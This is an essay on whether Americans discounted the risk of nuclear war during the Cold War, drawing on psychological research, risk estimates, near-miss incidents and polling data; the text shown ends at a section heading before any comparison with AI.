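# Did people discount the risk of nuclear war? Cold War evidence, its psychology, and the comparison with AI

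## What it would mean to discount the risk of nuclear war

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. For much of that time, each side had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and Americans knew it. When interviewers raised the subject, many people said a nuclear war had a fair chance of happening in their lifetimes and did not expect to survive one, yet most seldom worried about it and did nothing about it. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people were discounting the risk, that is, giving it less weight in belief, worry or action than the evidence or their own stated estimates called for.

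In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske compared the average American citizen facing the possibility of nuclear war to a friend with cancer. The friend has reason to think that she has a one-in-three chance of dying of it. Fiske based this figure on a Pittsburgh survey, in which people on average put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three, and on the common expectation of dying if it came. The friend imagines her death mostly in the abstract and believes that she cannot change her odds. If asked, she admits to fear, but she rarely thinks about the subject, seeks no support, joins no organisation and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and adaptable, while others say that she is suppressing her fear and denying reality. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so choosing between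 them requires another kind of evidence.

### The period in outline

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No other country had the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. In 1952 the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb, which draws on nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb by the mid-1950s.

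In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were closer to war than at any other time in the Cold War. The following year they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Relations eased further during détente, which began in the late 1960s. In 1972 the two governments agreed on their first limits on long-range weapons, but the number of warheads kept rising.

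Détente broke down in 1979, when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe. The tension lasted through 1983, when the first of those missiles arrived and American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. By then a campaign for a mutual "freeze" on nuclear arms had wide public support. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

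### Beliefs, feelings and actions

Fiske drew on more than 50 studies and sorted their results into beliefs, feelings and actions, which are standard categories in social psychology. Beliefs include how likely people think a war is, how they picture it and whether they expect to survive it. Fiske counts policy preferences, such as support for a nuclear freeze, as feelings, along with the emotions people report. Actions are political activity and preparations for survival. A person's beliefs, feelings and actions roughly agree on most issues, but Fiske found that people held bleak beliefs about nuclear war while worrying little and doing almost nothing about it.

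Researchers still use this division between beliefs, feelings and actions, and their questions are different enough that a person could easily score high on one and low on another. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. In one of the belief questions it reproduces, respondents rate the probability of a full-scale nuclear war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. In a typical question about feelings, they rate each item in a long list of possible worries, including nuclear war, from "not at all worried" to "very worried". In a questionnaire about actions, they report how often in the last four years they did things such as signing a petition. Only 22 of the 256 articles used a validated scale for beliefs (a set of questions that researchers have checked for whether it measures what it should),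 ten used one for actions and eight for feelings.

### Four things that "discounting" can mean

In the simplest sense, people discounted the risk of nuclear war if they put its probability too low. To show that they did, a researcher needs to know the actual probability. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) showed that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, by comparing their judgments with the actual frequencies. No such record exists for nuclear war, because nobody has yet used nuclear weapons in a war in which more than one country had them. Anyone who says that the public underestimated the danger is therefore comparing the public's guess with another estimate, from experts or from a study of near misses, and the claim is only as reliable as that estimate.

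Fiske's friend is open to a different criticism. Her estimate of the risk may be sound, but she may worry too little given that estimate. Testing this requires an estimate and a level of worry from the same person, because averages can mislead. If a third of the population expected war and lay awake over it while the rest thought it impossible and slept well, the averages would show a substantial probability and modest worry, even though everyone's feelings matched their beliefs. The test also requires a benchmark for how much worry a given risk deserves. Fiske uses cancer as hers, and says most people who heard such odds from a doctor would be considerably upset. The comparison is a little unfair, because a cancer patient already has the disease and may learn within a few years whether she will survive, whereas the Pittsburgh respondents were spreading their one-in-three chance over the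 rest of their lives.

People may also worry about nuclear war and then fail to act. To show that this is discounting, a researcher needs to know what they did, what else they could have done and what they thought it would achieve. The researcher also needs to compare their activity with how much people usually do about political issues. Fiske points out that most people pay little attention to politics and do little beyond voting, if they vote at all, so a citizen who never wrote to Congress about missiles may not have written about other issues either. Private precautions, such as building a shelter, should be counted separately because they do not depend on persuading a government.

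Economists use the word "discounting" in another sense again: an outcome counts for less because it comes later. This is time discounting, and it involves no mistake about probability. A man can fully believe in a one-in-three chance of war and still care less about a war in thirty years than about one next month. To detect this, an experimenter has to vary the delay while keeping the probability and the harm the same, which no general question about nuclear war can do. The idea also fits the case awkwardly, since the missiles could have arrived on any afternoon. The danger was in that respect a present one, if not always a clear one. (The phrase "clear and present danger" comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion for a unanimous US Supreme Court in *Schenck v. United States*, a 1919 case about a pamphlet against the military draft.)

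### From a yearly risk to a lifetime risk

Some respondents estimated the chance of war within ten years, and others the chance within their lifetimes. Analysts usually use an annual risk, the probability that war breaks out in a given year if it has not done so already. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman of Stanford University declines to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it makes no sense without a period of time.

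The conversion is simple. If the annual risk is p, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times, (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one war in T years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of war over 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, is 1 − 0.99^45, or about 36%. (Adding up the 45 annual risks gives 45%, which is too high because it counts histories in which war would have come in several different years more than once.) A chance P of war over T years corresponds to an annual risk of p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For an adult with 40 years to live, the average Pittsburgh answer amounts to about a one-in-three chance over that period, or about 1% a year. An even chance over ten years implies a much higher annual risk, about 6.7%.

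| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 45 years | Over 85 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 36% | 57% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 96% | 99.7% |

Few people can do this in their heads. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* gives the example of two drugs whose short-term risks of a side effect seem to differ negligibly, but whose ten-year risks are 10% and 26%. In one study it cites, only one or two people in a hundred solved a problem of this type. The same person might therefore dismiss a 1% annual risk of war but be appalled by a one-in-three risk over 40 years, without noticing that they are the same risk. That mistake would look like discounting, but fear would not be the cause.

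The formula assumes that every year carries the same risk, whatever happened the year before. Hydrologists assume this about floods. As the United States Geological Survey explains in *Floods*, a "100-year flood" has the same 1% chance of happening each year. The assumption is plainly false for the past risk of nuclear war. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. He keeps the constant rate for the future only because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

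When the risk varies from year to year, the total risk is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances of avoiding war, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on. A single year with a one-in-three risk and 39 years with none would give about the same total as 40 years at 1%. So someone who was terrified in October 1962 and rarely thought about the bomb in 1972 may have been tracking the danger quite closely, if she could tell from the news which months were dangerous.

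### Three explanations

If the gap between belief and worry is real, one explanation is that people were frightened but kept the fear out of awareness because it was too much to live with from day to day. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called such a loss of feeling psychic numbing. If he is right, calm answers to a pollster mean little. Distress should come out when a therapist or a patient interviewer gets past the first reply. People should actively avoid the subject, and a vivid reminder should make some of them turn away or go blank. Fiske is wary of observers who reach this conclusion from their own alarm. Researchers who study nuclear war tend to be worried about it, and they can easily assume that everyone else must be too, and must be hiding it. She calls this the false consensus bias.

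People may also have had little fear to hide. Attention is limited, and an event with no date and no precedent is easily crowded out by everyday concerns such as paying the rent. On this view, worry depends on salience, meaning how readily and how often an issue comes to mind without prompting. Worry should then rise when a crisis or a film puts the bomb in the news and subside when the coverage ends, and people should not resist being reminded. They should also be just as neglectful of less frightening dangers, such as a small yearly chance of a flooded basement. This explanation also covers errors of judgment like the one about cumulative risk. If such errors account for much of the neglect, telling people the risk over a lifetime instead of a year should raise their concern.

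Fiske gives considerable weight to a third account, in which the friend with cancer is behaving sensibly. She writes that staying relatively unworried and inactive is "not irrational" if people are correct in thinking that their activism would change nothing. Efficacy, the belief that one's own action or that of citizens together can change the outcome, then matters most. Among people who see the same danger, those with a strong sense of efficacy would act and the others would not. An inactive person would be able to discuss the war frankly, since she is not avoiding the subject. A critic can answer that even a very small chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe on this scale is worth an evening of letter-writing. Fiske replies that the size of an event should not be confused with anyone's ability to affect it, and she concedes that no one really knows whether citizen action makes nuclear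 war less likely. Her argument also defends inaction better than it defends calm, since people do not usually stop being afraid of something merely because they can do nothing about it.

These accounts can all be partly true, even of one person, who might stop thinking about the bomb because she feels powerless and seem to her therapist to be in denial. "Subconscious" fear therefore needs a clear definition. If calm people count as frightened simply because they are calm, no finding could count against the idea. To be testable, subconscious fear has to mean a reaction that a person does not report when asked in good faith but that another measure detects, such as a faster pulse at the picture of a mushroom cloud or a habit of leaving the room when the news turns to missiles. The researcher would have to say in advance who should show the reaction, and then compare them with people who are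 equally calm because they think nuclear war is impossible.

The scales that Kause and colleagues collected fall well short of this because they rely on self-reports. One scale for "denial" measures how optimistic people are about the human capacity to deal with nuclear weapons. Respondents in a study of psychic numbing reported whether they try to learn about nuclear war, and whether they discuss their feelings about it or block them. Anyone who blocks a feeling without knowing it cannot answer that last question correctly, and someone who finds the subject dull will give many of the same answers as someone who is numb. Clinical interviews go deeper, and by 1986 they had found intense fear in some people, but those people were not typical of the public. Fiske wanted in-depth interviews with a representative sample, and as far as she could tell, nobody had yet done them.

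## How great the danger was

The Pittsburgh respondents put the risk at 1% a year. People who took part in the worst crisis of the Cold War have also estimated it, as have people who later modelled how a war could start.

### What Kennedy and his advisers thought

The most frequently quoted estimate comes from President John F. Kennedy, who put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen reported the remark in *Kennedy* (1965), published after the president's death, so the figure is secondhand. Harvard Gazette (2007) instead attributes the same range to "historians" judging in hindsight, which presents a remembered remark as if it were a scholarly finding.

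Kennedy's advisers disagreed widely about the risk. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put it at "one in 100", a figure Hellman takes from a 1997 magazine article by Thomas Blanton. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, told a conference in 1987 that he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered leaving the White House one evening and fearing he would not live to see another Saturday night.

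They may not all have been estimating the same thing. Sorensen's phrase refers to war, and a war over Cuba could have begun with conventional bombs. Hellman reports Bundy's figure in one place as the risk of a nuclear exchange and in another as the odds of war. If Kennedy meant any war and Bundy meant a nuclear one, both could have been right only if a war over Cuba had at most a 3% chance of turning nuclear.

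What came out later makes that hard to believe. In 1992 Americans learned that the Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons for repelling an invasion, with the warheads stored separately but within easy reach. Most of Kennedy's advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and had given these weapons little or no thought. McNamara later said that the invading troops "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". But Kennedy acted more cautiously than he had planned to. On 23 October he and his advisers agreed to attack any missile site that shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot one down over Cuba and killed the pilot, but Kennedy held back, which infuriated his generals.

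### Turning one crisis into an annual risk

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, finding out how often the early steps occur, and estimating how likely each step is to lead to the next. Hellman illustrates this method with the Concorde that crashed near Paris in July 2000. Debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, but the fleet's tyres had burst or deflated 57 times, and six of those failures had punctured a tank. An analyst could have used these earlier failures to see that the aircraft was dangerous before one crashed.

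In 2008 Hellman applied the method to nuclear war. He later explained the reasoning to his students in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only wars that grow out of a crisis over Cuba, so his result is a lower limit on the total risk. He counted three events in the 50 years from 1960 that could have set off such a crisis: the American missiles sent to Turkey in 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for a missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is 6% a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so he multiplied by a third to get a 2% chance of a Cuban crisis each year.

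Hellman had only the participants' opinions to estimate the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. He chose a range of 10% to 50%, though in his later chapter he recalled it as 1% to 50%. He set aside the optimism of Bundy and Dillon because neither man had known about the battlefield weapons or the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines. His original range gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use a year. Hellman compared the final risk, that of full-scale war, to the risk from 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants built around one's home. At his figure of one catastrophic failure per million plant-years, that is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, so he must have put the chance that first use leads to full-scale war at about 10% to 50% as well.

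The arithmetic is sound but rests on very little data. Someone else might have listed ten triggering events or one, and the estimate of how often such events become crises comes entirely from 1962.

Hellman has since replaced the chain with a simpler argument that covers every route to full-scale war. A risk of 10% a year is probably too high, because the world would then have had only about one chance in a thousand of getting from 1955 to 2021 without a nuclear war. A risk of 0.1% a year is probably too low, because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. At a rate of one every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the one over Cuba, and he doubts that the world would survive them all. He therefore estimates the risk at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%.

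The lower limit depends on whose estimate of the risk in October 1962 one accepts. If each of the 15 crises carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance that at least one would end in war is 99.8%. With Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred, that chance falls to 14%, and 0.1% a year no longer looks too low.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches its missiles because it wrongly believes that the other has already done so. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch, and based it on the American warning system. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates a launch, duty officers confer. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm the launch, they hold a more serious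 conference to assess the threat. If they still find the evidence convincing, they brief the president, who may have up to half an hour to decide, or almost no time if the missile seems to come from a submarine close to shore.

Barrett and colleagues took the number of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. They took the chance of a US–Russian crisis from Hellman, with 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. During a crisis an alarm needs less confirmation to reach the president, and a single unresolved sensor reading can be enough. The most uncertain input is the chance that a leader who receives a false warning will launch, since no leader has ever done so. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the occasions on which leaders had held fire.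 After n such occasions, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one, in 1995, when the Russian warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket and Boris Yeltsin had to consider whether it was an American missile. With n = 1 the formula gives one in three, an estimate that mostly reflects the lack of evidence.

They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In the main version, a false alarm can start a war at any time, and about half the risk comes from periods of calm. In the other version, leaders believe a false alarm only during a crisis.

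| Estimate | What it covers | Middle value per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war that starts with a crisis over Cuba | none given | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale nuclear war by any route | about 1% | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues, main version | Launch on a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, crisis only | Launch on a false alarm during a crisis | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

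For Barrett and colleagues, the middle values are medians, and the ranges contain 90% of the model's results. The averages are higher, at 2% and 1%, because a few combinations of inputs produce very large risks.

Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, mapped many more routes to nuclear war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where they did the work, says that their model covers 14 scenarios. In six of them a state starts a nuclear war deliberately, and in the other eight it mistakenly believes that it is retaliating. The researchers also compiled 60 historical incidents that may have threatened nuclear war. They had the most detailed model but were the least willing to turn it into a percentage, and they gave none because they said this would take more analysis than one paper could hold.

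The Pittsburgh respondents' estimate of 1% a year falls within every range in the table except the one limited to Cuba. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite another estimate, a 61% chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 2011, or about 1.4% a year, but add that it is too early to say what the odds really were. The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, who derived it largely from a single crisis. Both also wrote mainly about the risk today, and the risk during the Cold War may well have been higher. Still, none of this work gives good reason to say that the average respondent underestimated the probability.

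### Four near misses

On 27 October 1962, the day the U-2 went down over Cuba, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been under water for a long time, temperatures on board were above 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and it had no contact with Moscow. According to a member of the crew, the captain took the charges for a real attack, thought that a world war might already have begun, and ordered his men to arm the torpedo. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, and the submarine surfaced. Hellman suggests that there was about a 25% chance they would have fired the torpedo, assuming that two officers had to agree and that each had an even chance of saying yes. His figure is a guess about how two men would have acted,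 and the story itself depends heavily on one witness.

On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, a military aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. The aide then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Someone had put a training tape for a military exercise into the computer.

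On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Relations were already very bad, since less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Barrett and colleagues count this as the equivalent of an American alarm that reached the threat assessment stage and went no further.

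In November of the same year NATO rehearsed the release of its nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gates considered it potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War. He wrote that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, seemed fixated on the idea that the United States was planning a nuclear strike and might disguise it as a routine exercise. The Harvard historian Mark Kramer calls the story of a close call "a mere myth". Hellman includes the episode in his list but thinks there may be some truth on both sides. The dispute is over what the Soviet leaders believed that week and what they were preparing to do. The episode would be much less alarming if the exercise frightened Soviet intelligence officers but not the men who could order a launch. Unlike the other three cases, Able Archer has no known moment when someone had to stop a launch, so its danger is easier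 to exaggerate and also harder to rule out.

The public did not know about most of this at the time. Petrov's decision became known only in the 1990s and the danger aboard B-59 only in 2002. Someone who felt safe in 1970 may have been wrong about the risk without ignoring any evidence available to her.

### Luck or safeguards

Hellman compares each year of the nuclear age to the toss of a coin that has so far always landed on tails, meaning peace. If it had dropped flat every time, one might conclude that it was heavily weighted towards tails, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it stood on its edge and leaned both ways before it fell. He also compares the near misses to the Concorde's burst tyres, which were early steps in a sequence that could have ended in disaster but happened to stop.

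The same incidents can also be evidence that the safeguards worked. In 1979 and 1983, part of the warning system went wrong, and other instruments or a person with good judgment exposed the mistake. The routine records are even more reassuring. The annual counts that Barrett and colleagues used total 999 first-stage alarms between 1977 and 1983. Six reached the threat assessment stage, and no American alarm is known ever to have reached the conference at which a president decides whether to launch.

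The world's survival of so many near misses is also a reason to think that most of them were not very close. If each of about 60 incidents had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the world would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through all of them. One or two, such as B-59, may still have been very close.

The safeguards are weaker in a severe crisis, which the routine records cannot show. Almost all of those 999 alarms came in ordinary times, when the officers had little reason to expect an attack. In a severe crisis the system requires less confirmation, and the people running it are frightened and short of sleep. The Cold War had only one crisis on the scale of Cuba to show how they would behave, and aboard B-59 the outcome depended on whether an overheated captain would listen to a colleague. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham doubts that luck and skill are alternatives.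 In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), he compares nuclear deterrence to flying. Passengers who land safely owe it mostly to good pilots and engineering, but some flights still crash, so every safe landing also involves a little luck.

### What 45 years without a war can prove

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that is only weak evidence about how high the risk was. Even with an annual risk of 3%, there would have been a 25% chance of 45 years without a war. The peaceful record becomes hard to explain only at an annual risk of around 10%, where that chance falls below 1%. Barrett and colleagues made a similar calculation for the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and found that the absence of war counts against a best estimate above about 8% a year. Below that level, the record does little to show whether people could reasonably ignore the danger or should have been seriously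 worried about it.

If a nuclear war would have left no historians, its absence from the record also cannot tell historians how great the danger was. If a thousand worlds each went through a Cold War under that condition, the historians in every surviving world would find no nuclear war in their records, whether 100 or 900 of the worlds had destroyed themselves.

The thought experiment exaggerates the problem. A war in 1962 would probably have left many people alive in South America and Africa, and some of them would have written about it. A peaceful record is therefore still some evidence that the risk was low, though weaker evidence than a similar run of years without floods, because floods leave plenty of witnesses. The upper limits proposed by Hellman and by Barrett and colleagues are less secure than the arithmetic implies, because both treat survival as ordinary evidence. False alarms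 are better evidence in this respect, because the ones that did not lead to war harmed no one who might have recorded them.

### The case that the danger was exaggerated

Some scholars think the alarm has always been overdone. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that nuclear weapons have frightened people far more than they have influenced events. In his view, the leaders of the major powers did not want another world war after 1945 and would have avoided one even without the bomb. If he is right, Hellman's 10% to 50% is far too high, because leaders in a crisis would look hard for a way out, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. His argument applies much less to inadvertent war, which can begin without either side wanting it.

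The sceptics can also point to forecasts that proved too pessimistic. As Beard and Bronson note, Kennedy expected perhaps 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. In *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age*, Fettweis (2019), a political scientist at Tulane University, found the same pattern after the Cold War. Experts forecast a spread of nuclear weapons across Asia and the Middle East, regional nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism. But by 2017 the number of nuclear states was the same as in 1990, and the world's warheads had fallen from about 59,500 to about 14,900. Fettweis observes that fear sells books, and suspects that some writers exaggerated to shock the public into paying attention.

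Fettweis thinks the Cold War was the more dangerous period and criticises experts for looking back on it with nostalgia, so his argument does not show that people were right to feel safe then. He also wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But his criticism of the forecasters is a good reason to be cautious about any estimate that depends mainly on expert opinion, including those above.

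Rendall replies to the sceptics that even a small risk becomes a large one if it continues for long enough. He thinks the annual risk is probably nearer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. At 1% a year, the chance of war reaches 50% after 69 years and 99% after about 460. At 0.1% a year, reaching those levels takes roughly ten times as long. He compares this to a city with ten murders a year, where people can be sure that someone else will be murdered unless something changes drastically, even though they can't name the next victim.

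The objection is that circumstances may well change. Rendall quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who remarked that over eight thousand years humanity may have other worries and colonies in space. The argument works only if the annual risk does not keep shrinking towards zero. A risk that begins at 1% and then falls by a fiftieth every year adds up to only about a 40% chance of war over all future time. Rendall accepts that a radical change in international politics could prevent a nuclear war, but he doubts that it will come by itself. He thinks each generation has a selfish reason to put it off, because it enjoys whatever peace and status nuclear weapons provide and will probably be gone before the war arrives. Someone who lived through the Cold War could have agreed with him completely and still not have expected to die in a nuclear war.

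## What people told pollsters

In the early years of the Cold War, most Americans expected another world war. From 1944 onwards, pollsters asked them roughly 200 times whether the country would be in one within a given period, from six months to the respondent's lifetime. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects the answers. Its main analysis covers 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963, after which pollsters almost stopped asking.

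| Period in the question | Average share expecting a world war |
|---|---|
| Six months | 15% |
| One year | 22% |
| Two years | 25% |
| Five years | 39% |
| Ten years | 62% |
| Twenty-five years | 72% |
| Lifetime | 63% |

The lifetime figure is lower than the 25-year one, probably because pollsters asked the two questions in different years. These figures are all shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. Someone whose estimate of the chance of war rises from 45% to 55% will probably switch their answer from no to yes, so a small change in everyone's judgment could change the results a lot.

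### How expectations followed the news

To find out why poll results varied, Mueller used a measure of tension from William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who had scored the front page of the *New York Times* for every day from January 1946 to December 1963. They scored reports of hostile and conciliatory behaviour by each side, giving more weight to stories with larger and more prominent headlines. Mueller then used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in poll results each factor accounted for. The period the question asked about accounted for 70% by itself, and adding the news scores and the Korean War raised the total to 90%.

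Expectations of war rose with the amount of hostile behaviour in the two months before a poll. Counting over one month or four would have worked almost as well, but counting over a year did worse. Hostile acts by the West in the ten days before a poll had an additional effect. Soviet conciliation lowered expectations only if it lasted for months. A conciliatory gesture in the ten days before a poll went with slightly higher expectations of war, and Mueller concludes that Americans at first treated such gestures with suspicion. The Korean War added about 14 percentage points beyond what the other factors predicted, and its effect faded slowly after the 1953 armistice.

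The National Opinion Research Center in Chicago (NORC) was conducting a survey in November 1950 when Chinese troops entered the Korean War. Of the people interviewed between 24 and 27 November, 37% expected a world war within two years. Of those interviewed between 28 November and 2 December, 58% did. The share expecting one within ten years rose less, from 73% to 82%. The two groups were different people, and those reached late in a survey may differ from those reached early, but that is unlikely to explain a 21-point rise. Expectations of war did not stay at their 1950 peaks for long.

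Answers to Gallup's five-year question varied even more. In March 1951, 76% expected a world war, compared with 19% in August 1959 and 53% in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis (Smith 2003, *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*). By April 1963, six months after the missile crisis, the figure had fallen to 24%, and only 5% expected a world war within a year. No national poll measured this expectation in the last week of October 1962, when it was probably at its highest.

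If the public had numbed itself to the bomb, it should have reacted less than this. The pattern fits better with people responding to whatever was in the news and then turning to other things. But it does not show that they judged the danger well. Mueller measured tension by what a newspaper printed, so he cannot separate a response to danger from a response to coverage. The fall in concern after each crisis is also ambiguous, because the risk itself falls when a crisis ends.

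Answers partly reflected education and temperament. Outside the Korean War years, about 26% of college-educated respondents expected a world war within five years, against 42% of those with only a grade-school education. When the question asked about ten years or more, the gap largely disappeared. People who expected war also tended to expect an economic depression, although unemployment itself had no measurable effect on expectations of war. Some of them may have been pessimistic in general.

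### What a change of wording could do

Mueller warns against using these polls to say how many Americans really thought war was coming. In the mid-1940s the Roper Poll asked people to choose between "probably" another big war in the next 25 to 30 years and "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people chose war than expected one within just ten years when asked with the usual wording. In late 1959 Gallup gave people a list of developments and asked which would have happened within 20 years. Fewer people picked "atomic war between Russia and America" than expected a world war within just five years when pollsters asked directly.

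In the spring of 1976, NORC tested the effect of wording by asking half of its sample whether they expected the United States to fight in a "war" within ten years, and the other half whether they expected a "world war". 57% expected a war and 43% expected a world war. After Korea and Vietnam, people could easily imagine a war that was not a world war. Mueller still trusts comparisons between polls that used the same wording, so this problem affects the 62% in the table but not the rise in November 1950.

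The same caution helps to resolve an apparent contradiction about the 1980s. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989, 29% did. Yet Fiske wrote in 1986 that the average person considered nuclear war within ten years "fairly unlikely". She was relying on another Gallup question from 1983, which was about nuclear war and offered degrees of likelihood instead of percentages. Roughly a quarter of the public called it very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest called it very likely or had no opinion.

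Those answers put the middle respondent on the border between "fairly unlikely" and "fairly likely". Fiske chose the more reassuring label, but the country was split almost evenly, and the 52% reflects nearly the same split from the other side. The two kinds of question also gave similar results later. In 1991, two years after the 29% result, Gallup found that 28% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years.

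The 52% is harder to reconcile with the one-in-three lifetime estimate from Pittsburgh. If 52% of people put the chance at 50% or more, the average estimate must have been at least 26%, even if everyone else said zero. A 26% chance over ten years is about 3% a year, three times the annual rate implied by the Pittsburgh estimate, or 70% over 40 years. A survey in Chicago found an average lifetime estimate of one in two, which is closer but still well below 70%.

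The difference between a world war and a nuclear war explains only part of the gap. Since 1946, between 63% and 79% of Americans had told pollsters that the next major war would have to be nuclear. Even if a third of the expected wars stayed conventional, the Gallup answers would imply a risk of nuclear war of nearly 2% a year. Timing may explain some of the rest, because Gallup asked at the end of 1983, after a very tense autumn. Some respondents may also have said "fifty-fifty" because they had no idea. Others may have given much the same number for ten years as for a lifetime, which is the error about cumulative risk again.

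### Images, survival, worry and the freeze

People asked to describe a nuclear war gave much the same answers in 1954 and 1982. A typical answer in the Pittsburgh survey was "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Fiske and her colleagues counted about twice as much abstract as concrete content in these descriptions, and more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering. Telephone interviews with strangers may encourage short, general answers. Some therapy patients reported much more vivid images, but they were not typical of the public.

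People became much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. In the 1950s about 40% rated their chances as poor, and by 1983 about 70% did. Respondents in the early 1950s talked about panic, food shortages and broken transport after an attack, which suggests that they expected to live through it. At that time, 68% thought the armed forces would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s, respondents no longer thought the military could prevent heavy damage.

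Fiske says this was the only major change and that beliefs about nuclear war had otherwise changed "remarkably little" in four decades. That is fair for the images people had of nuclear war, but not for how likely they thought war was. The share of people who told Gallup they expected a world war within five years fell from 76% to 19% within nine years, then more than doubled in the next two.

When interviewers asked people what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, they usually mentioned fear, terror, worry or sadness. But when asked how often they thought or worried about it, most said seldom. In one study, 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, with almost no difference between men and women, young and old, or rich and poor. They did not favour a freeze by the United States alone. Most of these supporters wrote no letters, signed no petitions, and neither joined nor gave money to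 any group campaigning for a mutual freeze.

These averages combine several different attitudes. Psychologists at Colorado State University sorted people by their outlook on the nuclear threat and compared their emotions. "Romanticists" thought human goodness would prevent a war and reported little anxiety. "Disarmists" reported the most thought, worry and anxiety. "Hedonists" considered war very probable but were only moderately worried, and saw it as a reason to enjoy themselves now. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, so they meant to do some good in the meantime. They also reported little anxiety. The romanticists' calm matched their beliefs, but the hedonists and fatalists come closer to what Fiske found puzzling, because they thought war could well happen and were still not very upset.

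### Asking about the bomb, and waiting for people to mention it

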